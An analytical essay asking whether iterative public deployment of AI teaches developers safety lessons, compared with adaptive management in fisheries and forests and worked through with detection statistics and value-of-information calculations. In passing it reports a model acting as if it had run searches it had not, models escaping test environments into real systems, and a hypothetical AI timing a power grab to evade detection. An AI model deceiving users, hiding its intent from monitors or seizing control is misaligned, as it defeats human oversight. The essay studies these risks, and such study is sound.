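# Does iterative public deployment produce safety learning for AI?

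## What iterative deployment promises, and what adaptive management tried

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps, watching how people use each release and how it fails, and using the results to shape the next. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, which presents it as a way of making AI safer. A developer could instead keep a system in the laboratory until its own staff were satisfied with it, then release it once. The case for releasing in steps rests on the belief that users will find things the laboratory misses.

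Ecologists made a similar case about fisheries and forests in the 1970s. They argued that nobody knew enough about a salmon run to manage it from a plan, so agencies should treat each policy as a test, monitor the result and adjust. This approach, called adaptive management, has a long and mostly disappointing record. It offers a way to ask whether AI developers learn from public release how to make the next model safe.

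### Releases, tests and watching

A company can practice iterative deployment without staged release, and vice versa. Iterative deployment involves a succession of systems, while in staged release the developer widens access to a single model step by step, for example from staff to selected partners to the public.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Public deployment makes the model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes the same distinction, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what people do with it and switch it off, but it can do neither once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are on other people's computers.

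An evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour under set conditions. Developers run most evaluations before release, though METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' written safety rules, also lists testing during training and after deployment. Monitoring means collecting data on a system while people are using it. Monitoring alone does not change a product, since a company can store every conversation for a year without acting on the data.

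### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It said it would therefore release new systems gradually, to a "steadily broadening group of people", and improve them as it learned. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that real-world deployment had given it insights it could not have gained otherwise.

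The fullest statement of the case for iterative deployment is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It compares two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. OpenAI uses the term for a future AI of very broad ability. In the discontinuous view, AI jumps from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. Today's systems are then useful only for practice, and it is prudent to treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. In the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now holds the continuous view, under which it says "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

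That conclusion depends heavily on progress being gradual and on lessons from one model applying to its successor. OpenAI does not treat the second assumption as settled, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The company claims in one sentence that iterative deployment has three benefits: developers learn about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get useful products. Deployment can bring one of these benefits without the others. A chatbot may be useful to millions of people, yet its developer may learn nothing about safety from it. Schools may adapt to students having chatbots by rewriting their examinations, whether or not the developer changes anything in response. Only the claim about learning is at issue here. The other two may well be true, and may even be sufficient reason to release a model, but they are not evidence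 that release makes the next model safer.

Developers can also learn from use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends iterative deployment with the case of a model that only a limited group inside the company could use. Staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured, paused access, built new evaluations and safeguards, and then restored limited access. At most, the episode supports limited internal use under close watch, and it does not show that the company would have learned more from a public release.

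OpenAI has itself limited the argument. The 2025 statement acknowledges that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits, in which case OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and applies to models that no customer has seen yet. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

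### Managing fisheries and forests as experiments

One strand of adaptive management began in fisheries. *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn 1975), a working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), used the Ricker model, a standard formula for fish populations. In one common form, S spawning fish leave S·e^(a − bS) young that survive to join the stock, where a sets how fast a small population grows and b sets how strongly crowding holds back a large one. The manager doesn't know a or b. If the fleet leaves the same number of spawners every year, the data cluster around one point on the curve, which isn't enough to estimate both. Changing the catch from year to year spreads the data out. Walters and Hilborn worked out how a manager should vary the harvest to learn about the population while still catching fish.

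Three years later, Walters and Hilborn (1978) complained in *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management* that fisheries managers usually built a prediction from the best available estimates and then fished somewhat more cautiously than it advised. That caution protects the stock, but nobody designed it to test the prediction. When things went wrong, the usual response was worse: "we bury our mistakes instead of learning from them".

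The broader strand, and the name, came from the Canadian ecologist C.S. Holling. According to *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015), his 1973 paper on resilience launched the work at the University of British Columbia. Resilience is a system's ability to take a disturbance, reorganise and go on working in much the same way. In its first experiments, the group modelled the development of recreational property on islands off the coast. Holling came up with the name on a flight home from a workshop in Venezuela, while thinking about the Managua earthquake, whose survivors had got more help from their extended families than from official services. The word "adaptive" struck him as right for ecosystems too. The term "adaptive management" first appeared in print in the book he was then planning and went on to edit, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*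 (Holling, 1978). Walters and Hilborn were among its twelve contributors, and Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978) addressed it to policy makers and managers unhappy with the traditional procedures.

IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a plain-language summary of the book, illustrates their complaint with a case from South Carolina, where engineers had diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor. The diversion failed to improve the natural flushing of silt and pollutants, and it created a pool of stagnant salt water that trapped them and raised the cost of dredging. But the scheme also generated electricity, so returning the river to its old course had become politically impractical. IIASA describes a pattern in which a large investment breeds commitment, and the commitment makes later change very hard. It recommended that managers keep gathering information after a project starts,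 and that they "observe change, evaluate it, and act on it".

Anyone who manages a system they do not understand faces what ecologists, borrowing from engineering, call the dual control problem. The action that looks best today may teach little, and the action that would teach most may cost something today. Adaptive management is an attempt to do both jobs with the same action. Drawing on several earlier guides, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, list six steps:

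1. Identify goals together with the people who have a stake in the outcome.
2. Specify several possible actions, one of which may be to do nothing.
3. Create a rigorous statistical way of interpreting how the system responds, usually with a model of the system, an experimental design or both.
4. Carry out the chosen action or actions.
5. Monitor the response, preferably at regular intervals.
6. Adjust the practice in the light of the monitoring.

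Steps 4 to 6 clearly correspond to releasing, watching and improving in OpenAI's account. Step 3 has a partial counterpart, since the company describes building evaluations around a "threat model", an account of how harm might occur. Step 2 has no clear counterpart, since nothing in the 2025 statement describes trying out rival safeguards to learn which works.

### Active, passive, and trial and error

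That gap is relevant to the distinction between passive and active adaptive management in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990). A passive manager uses past data to build a single best model of the system and acts as though it were correct. An active manager considers several rival models and chooses an action by weighing its expected short-term results against the long-term value of finding out which model is right.

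Walters and Holling's example is the Florida Everglades, where the number of wading birds had fallen drastically. In 1985 the authorities adopted a plan to release water into the national park in roughly its natural seasonal rhythm, on the hypothesis that the animals needed that rhythm. Walters and Holling pointed out two other possible explanations for the decline. White ibis might have moved their nesting north to the Carolinas, drawn by changes there. Or the birds might have depended on shallow marshes around the edge of the system, which farms and towns had drained and which lay mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would fail to recover and the monitoring would not show why.

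Their general objections to the passive approach were that it tends to confuse the effects of management with those of a changing environment, and that it can leave mistakes undetected. A right model and a wrong one may predict the same results for as long as everyone acts on the wrong one. For example, an AI developer who blocks every question about some class of chemicals, believing that most people who ask mean harm, will collect very little evidence that most of them do not.

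Westgate and colleagues prefer a looser definition, in which both active and passive management try to improve the system, and active management also sets out to reduce uncertainty. On that view, passive management makes sense wherever better knowledge would hardly change the outcome, and it is usually easier to carry out. But researchers in the field use the terms inconsistently. Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012), in *Adaptive management*, collected definitions from papers published in 2009, one of which defines passive management simply as "trial and error".

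Most of the field's founders would have objected to that. In trial and error, as Walters and Holling describe it, early choices are more or less haphazard and later ones favour whatever gave better results. Nobody uses a model to predict the results in advance. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, compares trial and error with adaptive management in a table of ways to learn, shortened here.

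| Way of learning | Kind of observation | What it yields | Lee's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Controlled, to infer cause | Theory that works, perhaps over a narrow range | Molecular biology |
| Adaptive management | Systematic monitoring, to detect surprise | Strong inference, perhaps too late for prediction or control | Green Revolution agriculture |
| Trial and error | Directed at a particular problem | Knowledge that works but may be inconsistent | Mass production |
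| Unmonitored experience | Casual | Plausible ideas whose test is political | Most laws |

Factories improve by trial and error, and Lee remarks that it is unusually systematic by the standards of most public policy. Its weakness is in identifying causes. People tend to notice a problem when it is at its worst, and extreme conditions usually ease by themselves, so managers get credit for improvements they may not have caused. Lee calls such false connections between cause and effect "superstitious learning". An AI company that adds a filter during a wave of misuse could likewise wrongly credit the filter when misuse falls.

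### How far the comparison carries

Fisheries agencies and AI companies both act repeatedly on systems they only partly understand, and both have goals besides learning. Lee observes that a good scientist pursues surprises, while a manager is rewarded for steadfastly pursuing objectives. An agency's objective may be this year's catch or the supply of electricity. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, describes AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", and under the commercial lens it credits competition with driving progress. An organization with such interests has reasons to make its next release that don't depend on what it learned from the last one. Other people will also resist a change of course, such as loggers in an agency's case and, in an AI company's, customers who have built a business on a particular model.

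AI deployment differs greatly from ecosystem management, in ways that both help and hinder learning. Walters and Holling warn that some ecosystem responses take decades to unfold, and an institution may not last long enough to measure them. AI products change within weeks, so a developer can release, observe and revise a product many times before a forester gets a first result. But this speed also means that the product, its users and its safeguards may all have changed before anyone works out what caused a failure.

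Data are also cheaper to collect in AI. Ecologists spend a lot on each observation, whereas a chatbot's conversations already pass through the company's servers. Comparison is easier too. A software company can show two versions of a safeguard to two groups of users at the same time. By contrast, the Colorado River below Glen Canyon has only one dam controlling its flow, as Westgate and colleagues note, so nobody can treat half of the river and leave the other half alone.

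Despite these advantages, AI companies face adversaries. People who want forbidden help from a chatbot look for gaps in its safeguards and share what they find, so a measure that worked in March may fail in June, whereas salmon do not try to evade a biologist's count. The financial incentives also differ. An experimental cut in the catch immediately reduces a fishery's income, which is one reason agencies avoid such experiments. An AI company earns money from a release and loses money if what it learns leads it to pause.

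So the record of fisheries and forests cannot settle whether iterative deployment works. Its use is to show where the loop can break.

### Four questions

To test a claim that a release taught a developer something about safety, one can ask whether anyone noticed the problem, whether they found its cause, whether a decision changed, and whether the change lasted in later systems. The first three questions are close to IIASA's advice to observe, evaluate and act. The fourth matters more in AI than in ecology because an AI developer keeps replacing the system it has been learning about.

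Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines and opens it to one pharmacy chain's customers before a public launch. In the second week, pharmacists report that it quoted adult painkiller doses to parents asking about their children. Someone at the company reads the reports, so the answer to the first question is yes.

The cause is less clear. The model may have the wrong doses for children, or it may lose track of the child's age in a long conversation. The company could add a warning and wait for complaints to fall, but complaints might fall anyway. Instead, its engineers randomly select half of the conversations and add a reminder of the child's age at every turn. The errors nearly disappear in that half and continue in the other, so this active test shows that the model was losing track of the age.

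Before the trial began, the company committed in writing that its head of product would postpone the launch if there was more than one wrong dose in 5,000 conversations. This rule is a decision trigger, which means that a measured result, chosen in advance, obliges a named person to take a stated action. The trial found three wrong doses in 5,000 conversations, so the head of product postponed the launch. Without the rule, the same reports might have gone into a monthly summary while the launch went ahead on schedule. That would have been nominal learning, in which data and reports accumulate but no later decision depends on them.

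Organisation theorists call this kind of repair single-loop learning, because the company changes its methods but keeps its goal of answering questions about doses. Asking whether an assistant should quote children's doses at all would have been double-loop learning, which involves revising the goal.

Six months later, a new model replaces the old one. The reminder about age was an instruction attached to the old model, and nobody copies it to the new one or repeats the test on children's doses, so the error returns. The company noticed the problem, found its cause and changed a decision, but this did not make its next system safer.

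## What a staged release can detect, and when the information has value

The wrong painkiller doses in the pharmacy example were easy to find because they turned up in about one conversation in 1,700 and pharmacists recognised them on sight. Many failures that matter for safety are far rarer, and some produce no complaints. Whether a limited release reveals such a failure depends largely on how often the failure occurs and how many conversations the release includes.

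### How rare a failure can be and still show up

Suppose a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison gas once in 100,000 conversations. If the developer runs 10,000 test prompts that resemble real use, the chance of seeing this failure at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%.

A clean test still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below 1 in 100. For the developer with 10,000 clean prompts, the limit is about 1 in 3,300.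 On a service with 10 million conversations a day, the failure in this example would occur about 100 times daily, but the clean test could not rule out 3,000.

That limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative may backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the rate. If the previous model failed once in 50,000 conversations, its successor's rate is probably closer to that than to 1 in 3,300.

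Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still draw a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, so they estimate that probability, p, for each prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the top ten scores and extend it to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to draw a harmful answer.

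Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts give useful warning of failures nobody has yet seen. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Unlike real attackers, the simulated attackers in the misuse experiments also did not adapt to the model's refusals.

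A rate of one in 100,000 is plausible. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of conversation, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They also looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic, with a detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000. A new failure that occurred once in 100,000 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

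### From a failure to someone who has read it

Now suppose the developer releases the model to 1% of the service. That covers 100,000 conversations a day and 700,000 a week, so the failure should occur about seven times in the first week. Because the release covers more conversations than the test, the chance that the failure occurs at least once that week is about 99.9%, compared with 10% in the test.

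But nobody can read 700,000 conversations, so the developer relies on an automated monitor to flag suspicious ones. A good monitor might catch 80% of the real failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other conversations. In a week, it would raise about 700 false alarms and catch five or six real failures. If reviewers read a random 5% of the flagged conversations, they would read about 35, and the chance of finding at least one real failure would be about 24%.

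OpenAI has had this problem with its own data. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A footnote compares finding such conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The failure in the example above is ten times rarer than that disease.

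Releasing the model more widely does not improve the chance of finding a real failure if the number of reviewers stays the same. Real failures and false alarms increase in the same proportion, so 35 flags drawn from the whole service are no more likely to include a real failure than 35 drawn from 1% of it. The company would cause a hundred times as many failures and still have a 24% chance of reading about one. Reading half the flags from the small release, about 350 a week, would raise that chance to 94%. Ranking the flags by seriousness would also help, as would a good channel for users' complaints if the people who see the failure have some reason to report it.

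### What a pilot is worth

Finding a failure is useful only if somebody can act on it. According to Runge (2011), uncertainty matters in adaptive management when it affects which action is preferred and monitoring can reduce it. Decision analysts measure the first condition by the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves when the decision-maker learns something before choosing.

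Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its new model is safe. Widening access brings a payoff of +10 if the model is safe and −40 if it is unsafe, and holding it back brings 0. Widening blind is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so the best blind choice is to hold, for 0. A developer who could learn the truth first would widen only the safe model, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Perfect information is therefore worth 7. In the general formula given by Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, p(s) is the probability of each state of the world s, and V(a, s) is the outcome of action a in that state:

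Value of perfect information = Σ p(s) · max V(a, s) − max Σ p(s) · V(a, s)

The first term picks the best action separately for each state. The second has to pick a single action for all of them.

If the company has already committed to launching on a fixed date, the expected payoff is −5. A pilot before that launch, however well run, doesn't change this payoff, so it has no value unless it can change the safeguards used at launch or a later decision about another model. Someone should be able to name the decision that the pilot could change.

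Real pilots give imperfect information. Canessa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which managers may move 50 threatened frogs to a new site that has an even chance of harbouring a deadly fungus. Leaving the frogs where they are keeps the population at 100. Moving them gives 135 if the site is clean and 55 if it is infected, an average of 95, so without more information the managers should not move them. Knowing for certain whether the site is infected would raise the expected population by 17.5 frogs. A single laboratory test that detects the fungus 73% of the time, and correctly clears a clean site 94% of the time, would raise it by 10.4, because the managers would move the frogs if the result were negative.

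The same reasoning applies to the week-long release. Here "unsafe" means the model has the one-in-100,000 failure, and we assume that reviewers recognise a real case when they read one. The values below leave out the harm done during the pilot.

| Flags read in the week | Chance of finding the failure if it exists | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 94% | 6.3 |
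| All | 99.6% | 7.0 |

The pilot in the first row has zero value even though the developer can hold the model back. When reviewers read so few flags, a clean week is weak evidence, and widening the release after one would still lose about 2 on average. The developer should therefore hold the model back whatever the pilot finds. With these payoffs, a pilot must catch an unsafe model at least 42% of the time to have any value.

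### When testing before release is already strong

The value of a pilot also depends on the developer's initial confidence. With the same payoffs, widening the release without a pilot becomes the better choice once the chance that the model is safe passes 80%. Perfect information is worth 8 at that point, and its value falls as confidence rises, to only 0.4 at 99%. Similarly, Canessa and colleagues find that the frog test has no value if managers initially put the chance that the fungus is present below 6% or above 74%, because no result would change their decision.

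This is the basis of an argument that staged release matters less than its advocates suppose. A narrow first release can add little if the developer's tests reliably draw out dangerous abilities, the developer leaves a safety margin for what the tests miss, and its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. The argument is stronger for a model that is hardly more capable than one already in public use.

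The logic is sound, but the developer needs evidence to justify that confidence. A clean run of 10,000 prompts would raise the 70% belief in the example only to 72%, since an unsafe model passes such a test nine times in ten. Larger pre-release checks can detect rarer failures, but they also have limits. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model, and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Strong testing probably does make much of a staged release redundant for common failures, but often not for rare ones, and a release with few reviewers won't make up for what testing misses.

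### Acting well now or learning for later

Without further information, the best choice in the example is to hold the model back, but a developer that only does this learns nothing from use and may never release a safe model. Opening the model to 1% of the service has a negative expected payoff in the short run. If harm and benefit scale with the number of conversations, the expected loss is at most 0.05, or 1% of 5. In return, the company gets information worth 6.3 if its reviewers read half the flags. The small loss is clearly worth taking in this simple case of the dual control problem.

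Bar-Shalom and Tse, who studied the control of systems with unknown properties, split the best policy into two parts. Caution avoids costly errors while knowledge is poor, and probing disturbs the system in order to improve that knowledge. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, set out the same trade-off for fisheries as a calculation that runs backwards from the future. In simplified form:

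V(I) = max over u of E[v(u) + V(I′)]

Here, I is what the manager knows now, u is the action, v(u) is its immediate payoff, and I′ is what the manager will know after seeing the result. An action with a lower immediate payoff can still be the best choice if it leaves the manager better informed for later decisions.

In one of Walters's examples, a manager chooses among five levels of fish to leave as spawners and has two models of the population. The third level is best if the first model is right, but both models predict the same result there, so a manager who settles on it will never find out if that model is wrong. The fifth level is highly informative but is not the best choice under either model. Walters shows that compromises can also be poor for learning, because a fishing effort halfway between the levels that are best under each model may be one where both predict the same result.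 A developer unsure whether a strict filter is necessary could make a similar mistake by giving everyone a mild one, which might produce tolerable results whether or not a strict one was needed.

When learning is slow because the data are noisy or the monitoring is poor, Walters advises looking for better monitoring before trying a bolder experiment. For the company that reads 5% of its flags, this means adding reviewers before releasing to more users.

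The value of what a release teaches also depends on how much time remains to use it. *Experimental or precautionary?* (2008) compares harvest strategies for a hypothetical population over different time horizons. Over short and medium horizons, the best strategy could be a cautious one even after counting the value of learning, because too little time remained for an experiment to make up for its losses. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a two-month pilot leaves only four months to apply its findings to that model. A longer horizon is justified only if the lesson also applies to the next model.

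### When everything changes at once

Suppose reviewers read enough flags to estimate the failure rate, and the rate halves the month after the company ships a new model. If the company also updated its filter that month, and the school holidays began, nobody can tell which change caused the drop. This confounding leads to what Lee calls superstitious learning. Walters and Holling identify one source of confounding in ecosystems when they write that "the act of management changes the system being managed".

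In OpenAI's figures, Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and other adjustments during deployment confound the comparison. If a rate moves that much while the model stays the same, a drop after a new release is weak evidence that the new model caused it.

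Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006), in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, ask managers to account for background trends and the cumulative effects of earlier actions when they design a study. A developer can do this with a randomly chosen comparison group, as in the pharmacy example.

But even a proper comparison is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a new safeguard halves the rate of the one-in-100,000 failure. The company gives it to users who account for 1% of conversations and withholds it from a matching group. It should see seven cases a week without the safeguard and three or four with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about seven weeks, assuming it finds every case. If it learns only of the 5% that reviewers happen to read, it needs more than three years. By then the model, the filter and the users will all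 have changed. The company also puts some people at risk to learn this, because it withholds a promising safeguard from them.

### Harms that a release cannot safely teach about

Some harms are too rare for a pilot to detect reliably. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 7% chance of occurring during the week-long release, but it occurs about once a day after the whole service has the model. The company can wait for such a failure to appear and then fix it if each case is a minor embarrassment, but not if the first case could kill many people.

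Slow harms are a different problem, because a week of data cannot show what six months of use does to someone. OpenAI estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In May 2026, it described risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, with signals spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A reviewer who reads one flagged exchange may see nothing wrong. A longer study would help, but Gregory and colleagues note that it would cost more and give outside influences more time to contaminate the results.

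Other harms are hidden. Someone who gets useful help with a weapon will not report it, and the company's servers will not record what they do next. A model that misleads its users may also be hard to catch. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and that future models' reasoning may be less legible.

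A company can't reverse some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. Even with a hosted model, it can't erase instructions that a user has already copied. In these cases, a release may produce excellent information, but only after the company has made the one decision that the information could have improved.

### Seven screening questions

In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine (2026) say they think agencies should screen for such difficulties before calling anything adaptive management. They offer seven questions based on an earlier technical guide for the US Department of the Interior. A single "no" means that the agency should consider another way of making the decision. The answers for a frontier model release follow.

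1. Does the decision-maker have legal authority over the problem? For a model on the developer's own servers, largely yes, since the company sets the terms of access. It has much less control over what people do with the answers, and very little over copies of published weights.

2. Does the decision recur? Usually. Williams and colleagues analysed four successive GPT-5-series deployments in a period of about eight months. But the first release of a model with a new and dangerous ability may be closer to a one-off, because the company cannot take that decision again once the ability is public.

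3. Can the people with a stake in the outcome compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives? This is doubtful. How much misuse is acceptable in return for a more helpful model is a question of values, and many of those at risk are not customers. Even the narrower question of what a good answer looks like divides experts. When OpenAI had clinicians judge responses about mental health, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

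4. Can the decision-maker list a finite set of options? Yes, and easily: hold the model, open it to 1% of users or to everyone, remove a feature, or go back to the old version.

5. Can scientists build plausible models of how the system will respond, and put numbers on the main uncertainties? They can for known failures, as the forecasts by Jones and colleagues show. They have far less to go on when users adapt to a new ability or attackers invent a new method. Johnson and Pine consider adaptive management a poor fit for "deep" uncertainty, where "we don't know what we don't know".

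6. Can monitoring compare what happened with what the models predicted? It can for failures that are common and visible. For rare failures, the answer depends on how many flags people read, and for hidden ones it is mostly no.

7. Can later decisions change in response to what people learn? Technically, a company can change or withdraw a hosted model within hours. Whether it will is another matter if it has promised customers a launch date, which is why some developers and regulators try to fix in advance which findings would stop a release. For published weights the answer is no.

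A hosted chatbot that sometimes invents references could pass all seven, provided that the developer can settle on an acceptable error rate and is free to delay. A model that might help someone make a pathogen does much worse on them. Its first release may be the only one that matters, attackers' use of it is hard to predict, monitoring may miss the one harmful conversation, and withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't take back the information it revealed. Under Johnson and Pine's rule, its developer should decide about release in some other way, using evidence gathered while it still controls the model.

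## Whether lessons from weaker AI models carry over to stronger ones

A pilot, however well staffed, teaches a developer about the model in the pilot. The developer also needs the lesson to hold for the next model, which may be more capable and may fail in other ways. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment runs roughly as follows:

1. AI abilities grow without large jumps from one model to the next.
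2. The next model's failures, and the remedies for them, will therefore resemble those of the current one.
3. Public use brings out failures that tests miss, and the developer learns to fix them.
4. Releasing the current model therefore makes the next one safer.

OpenAI offers little evidence for the claim about smooth growth. It says models have become steadily more useful over the years and calls this an advantage for safety. Google DeepMind has made the argument in much more detail.

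### How smooth progress has been

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI. One of its core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, research effort and data increase. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each model in turn and need not prepare now for arbitrarily powerful systems. Shah and colleagues also argue that releasing a model helps reveal its abilities, because users collectively will probably find any that the company overlooked.

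The assumption allows for sudden improvements if they are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, if each is confined to a narrow ability, and if none takes a model from incapable to reliable at a task in one jump. These limits make the assumption testable, since it would fail if a modest increase in computing power produced a model that could suddenly do many dangerous tasks reliably.

Shah and colleagues cite a historical study that looked for abrupt progress in technologies people were working hard to improve. It found some jumps but suggested that they are uncommon. Scores on broad AI benchmarks have also been fairly predictable. One study extrapolated them across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using 20 times less computing power than the model used.

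Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but most of the sudden gains in the literature were under 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few jumps from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made one on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a task chosen to trip up language models. Each jump came with roughly ten times more training computation.

There is good evidence that average ability rises smoothly, but weaker evidence that the particular abilities that make a model dangerous do too. Some researchers have made apparent jumps in ability disappear by switching to a smoother measure, such as partial credit for nearly correct answers. Shah and colleagues point out that this may be hindsight, because researchers choose the smoother measure after seeing the jump. They add that what matters in practice is often whether the model can do the task. They also worry that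 someone outside the company could discover a new way of prompting or equipping a model already in public use that greatly improves it. Many people would then suddenly have abilities that no safety test covered.

Approximate continuity does not limit how much AI can progress in a month. Shah and colleagues think AI could automate much of AI research and speed it up drastically. They would still call this progress continuous, because research effort would have risen too, but people would have less time to learn from each model. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI who doubts that this will happen soon, gives an example in which one model takes eight months to train, the next takes four and the one after that takes two. One more halving would bring the time down to a month. The comparison of safeguards described earlier, which needed seven weeks even if the company found every failure, would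 then take longer than training a new model. Shah and colleagues propose having AI do more of the safety work, which would make the learning depend on AI systems that people can trust.

### Smooth abilities and sudden failures

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that a safeguard can stop working abruptly even if abilities rise smoothly. He supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but disputes OpenAI's assumptions that AI will remain a "mere tool", that economic life will stay recognisable, and that progress will bring no abrupt phase changes. He uses "phase changes" to mean points where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats.

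Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible phase changes in OpenAI's history. A benchmark average could rise smoothly through all of them, so he may be right, and so may Shah and colleagues. Mowshowitz worries more about future changes, in which the ability that defeats a safeguard also makes its failure more dangerous. His objection would be weaker if safeguards built for one model kept working, with little change, for several successors with new kinds of ability. OpenAI partly concedes his point when it cautions that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, but that caveat gives no guidance on which lessons to trust.

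Mowshowitz also defends OpenAI's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, because people were demanding that OpenAI release the full model immediately when nobody knew what effect it would have. OpenAI tested the danger while it could still turn the model off, which he considers the whole point of iterative deployment. He thinks the practice is valuable only if a developer also uses it to decide when to stop.

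In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After that point, they argue, one failure is fatal. The book's supporting material compares the problem to testing whether a co-worker could safely run a country by making him the mock dictator of a town. His good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople could still overpower him.

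In *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025), Barak expects a long series of AI models, each with somewhat more ability and responsibility than the last. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If alignment (making an AI's aims match its developers' intentions) goes wrong, he expects visible failures of increasing size well before any could be catastrophic. He doesn't promise that people will act on these failures, and says humanity may have "many shots" and miss them all.

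A commenter on Barak's post showed how steady growth could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI would try to seize power only once it estimated its chance of success at 23%, and that this estimate rises by one percentage point a day. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong, and on the 23rd it tries. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. They might then learn something if they stopped it.

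Barak replied that many copies of many companies' models will be in use, and some would give themselves away. If each of 10,000 copies independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is above 99.99%. But copies of the same model share weights and may all avoid doing so for the same reason, so the true chance could be far lower. His argument is stronger for models from different developers.

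Barak has said he would move towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view if AI systems crossed a threshold and began to behave completely strategically, or if a new method reached arbitrary levels of intelligence without more computing power. A disaster caused by a model whose predecessors had shown only trivial faults would also be strong evidence against his view.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, gave Barak an opposing prediction. He expected that before any AI succeeded in scheming against its developer, there would be no case of one taking over a data centre and then being caught. Several such cases, he wrote, would give people real opportunities to learn to control AIs that powerful. In the 2026 break-ins from test environments, models got into real systems and people found out. That was a step in the direction Barak predicted, but it fell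 well short of the incident Kokotajlo described.

### When trial and error stops working

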